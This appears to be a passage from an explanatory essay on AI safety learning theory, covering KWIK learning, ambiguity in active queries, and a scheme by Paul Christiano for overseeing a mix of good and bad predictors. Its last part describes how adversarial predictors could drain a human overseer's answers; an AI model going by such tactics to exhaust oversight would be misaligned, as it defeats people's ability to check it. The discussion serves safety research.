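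They want guarantees such as no significant mistakes after a certain period, so a method that is right 95% of the time isn't good enough. KWIK learning comes closest to providing these, but they note that efficient algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite ones. An agnostic version can sometimes work without a correct hypothesis, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. If the number doubled with each feature, 20 features would require about a million labels.

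Hanneke's later result on infinite classes shows that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. For yes-or-no answers, no algorithm can provide the full guarantee for a rich class, so researchers have to restrict the class, the order of situations or the kinds of mistake that count. The UK agenda lists a related open problem, which is whether an oversight method can decline to judge unsafe questions and still guarantee a limit on the total loss.

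#### Asking about the right ambiguity

In *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a note on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that counting label queries captures the problem. A system that has learned to detect brightness might show the user blank images at various brightness levels and ask whether each one is a tank. The user says no, and the system learns a more exact brightness boundary. With 256 levels, binary search finds that boundary in eight questions. One picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day would test whether the user meant the system to detect brightness, but none of those eight questions does.

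This criticism applies to a learner whose class contains only brightness rules. If the class also includes rules about the type of tank, the learner can choose a picture that the two kinds of rule label differently. But the theory doesn't distinguish between a new idea and a small adjustment to an old one, since both are rules that label some situation differently.

The opposite problem is a class with too many hypotheses. Suppose the robot considers 1,000 details that might affect whether it should tidy something up, such as the colour of the wallpaper or the weather outside. Each detail needs its own question, and only one, whether a child made the object, matters to the owner. If the robot asks in random order and the owner stops answering after 50 questions, there is a 5% chance that it has asked about the detail that matters.

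Arbital's *Reliable prediction* mentions a similar problem, that active learners may ask "weird" questions instead of informative ones. It suggests drawing questions from a realistic model of the questions that come up. This would remove the blank images, but not the wallpaper, which is part of every real room. Asking only about differences that affect what the robot should do, as in the previous section, doesn't remove the wallpaper either, because under one candidate the wallpaper affects what the robot should do. The robot also needs some prior judgement about which candidates are plausible. If it ignores a group of candidates with a combined probability of 1%, it has a 1% chance of ignoring the true one, provided its probabilities are right.

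Some of the candidates may also be actively harmful. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* builds on a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for a system with several predictors of human answers. One predictor is good and the rest may be arbitrarily bad, but the system doesn't know which one is good. Christiano proposes finding questions on which the predictors disagree and asking a person to answer them.

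If every predictor gives a definite answer and the person is always right, 99 bad predictors can cause at most 99 questions, because each answer rules out at least one of them. If the predictors give probabilities instead, the bad ones can cause far more questions. Suppose the good predictor gives a "yes" a 50% chance, which is correct, and a bad one gives it 60%. It takes about 270 answers to tell which of them is right with 95% confidence. If the 99 bad predictors disagree with the good one in this way, one after another, they could use up about 27,000 answers, and their disagreements would determine which questions the person is asked.
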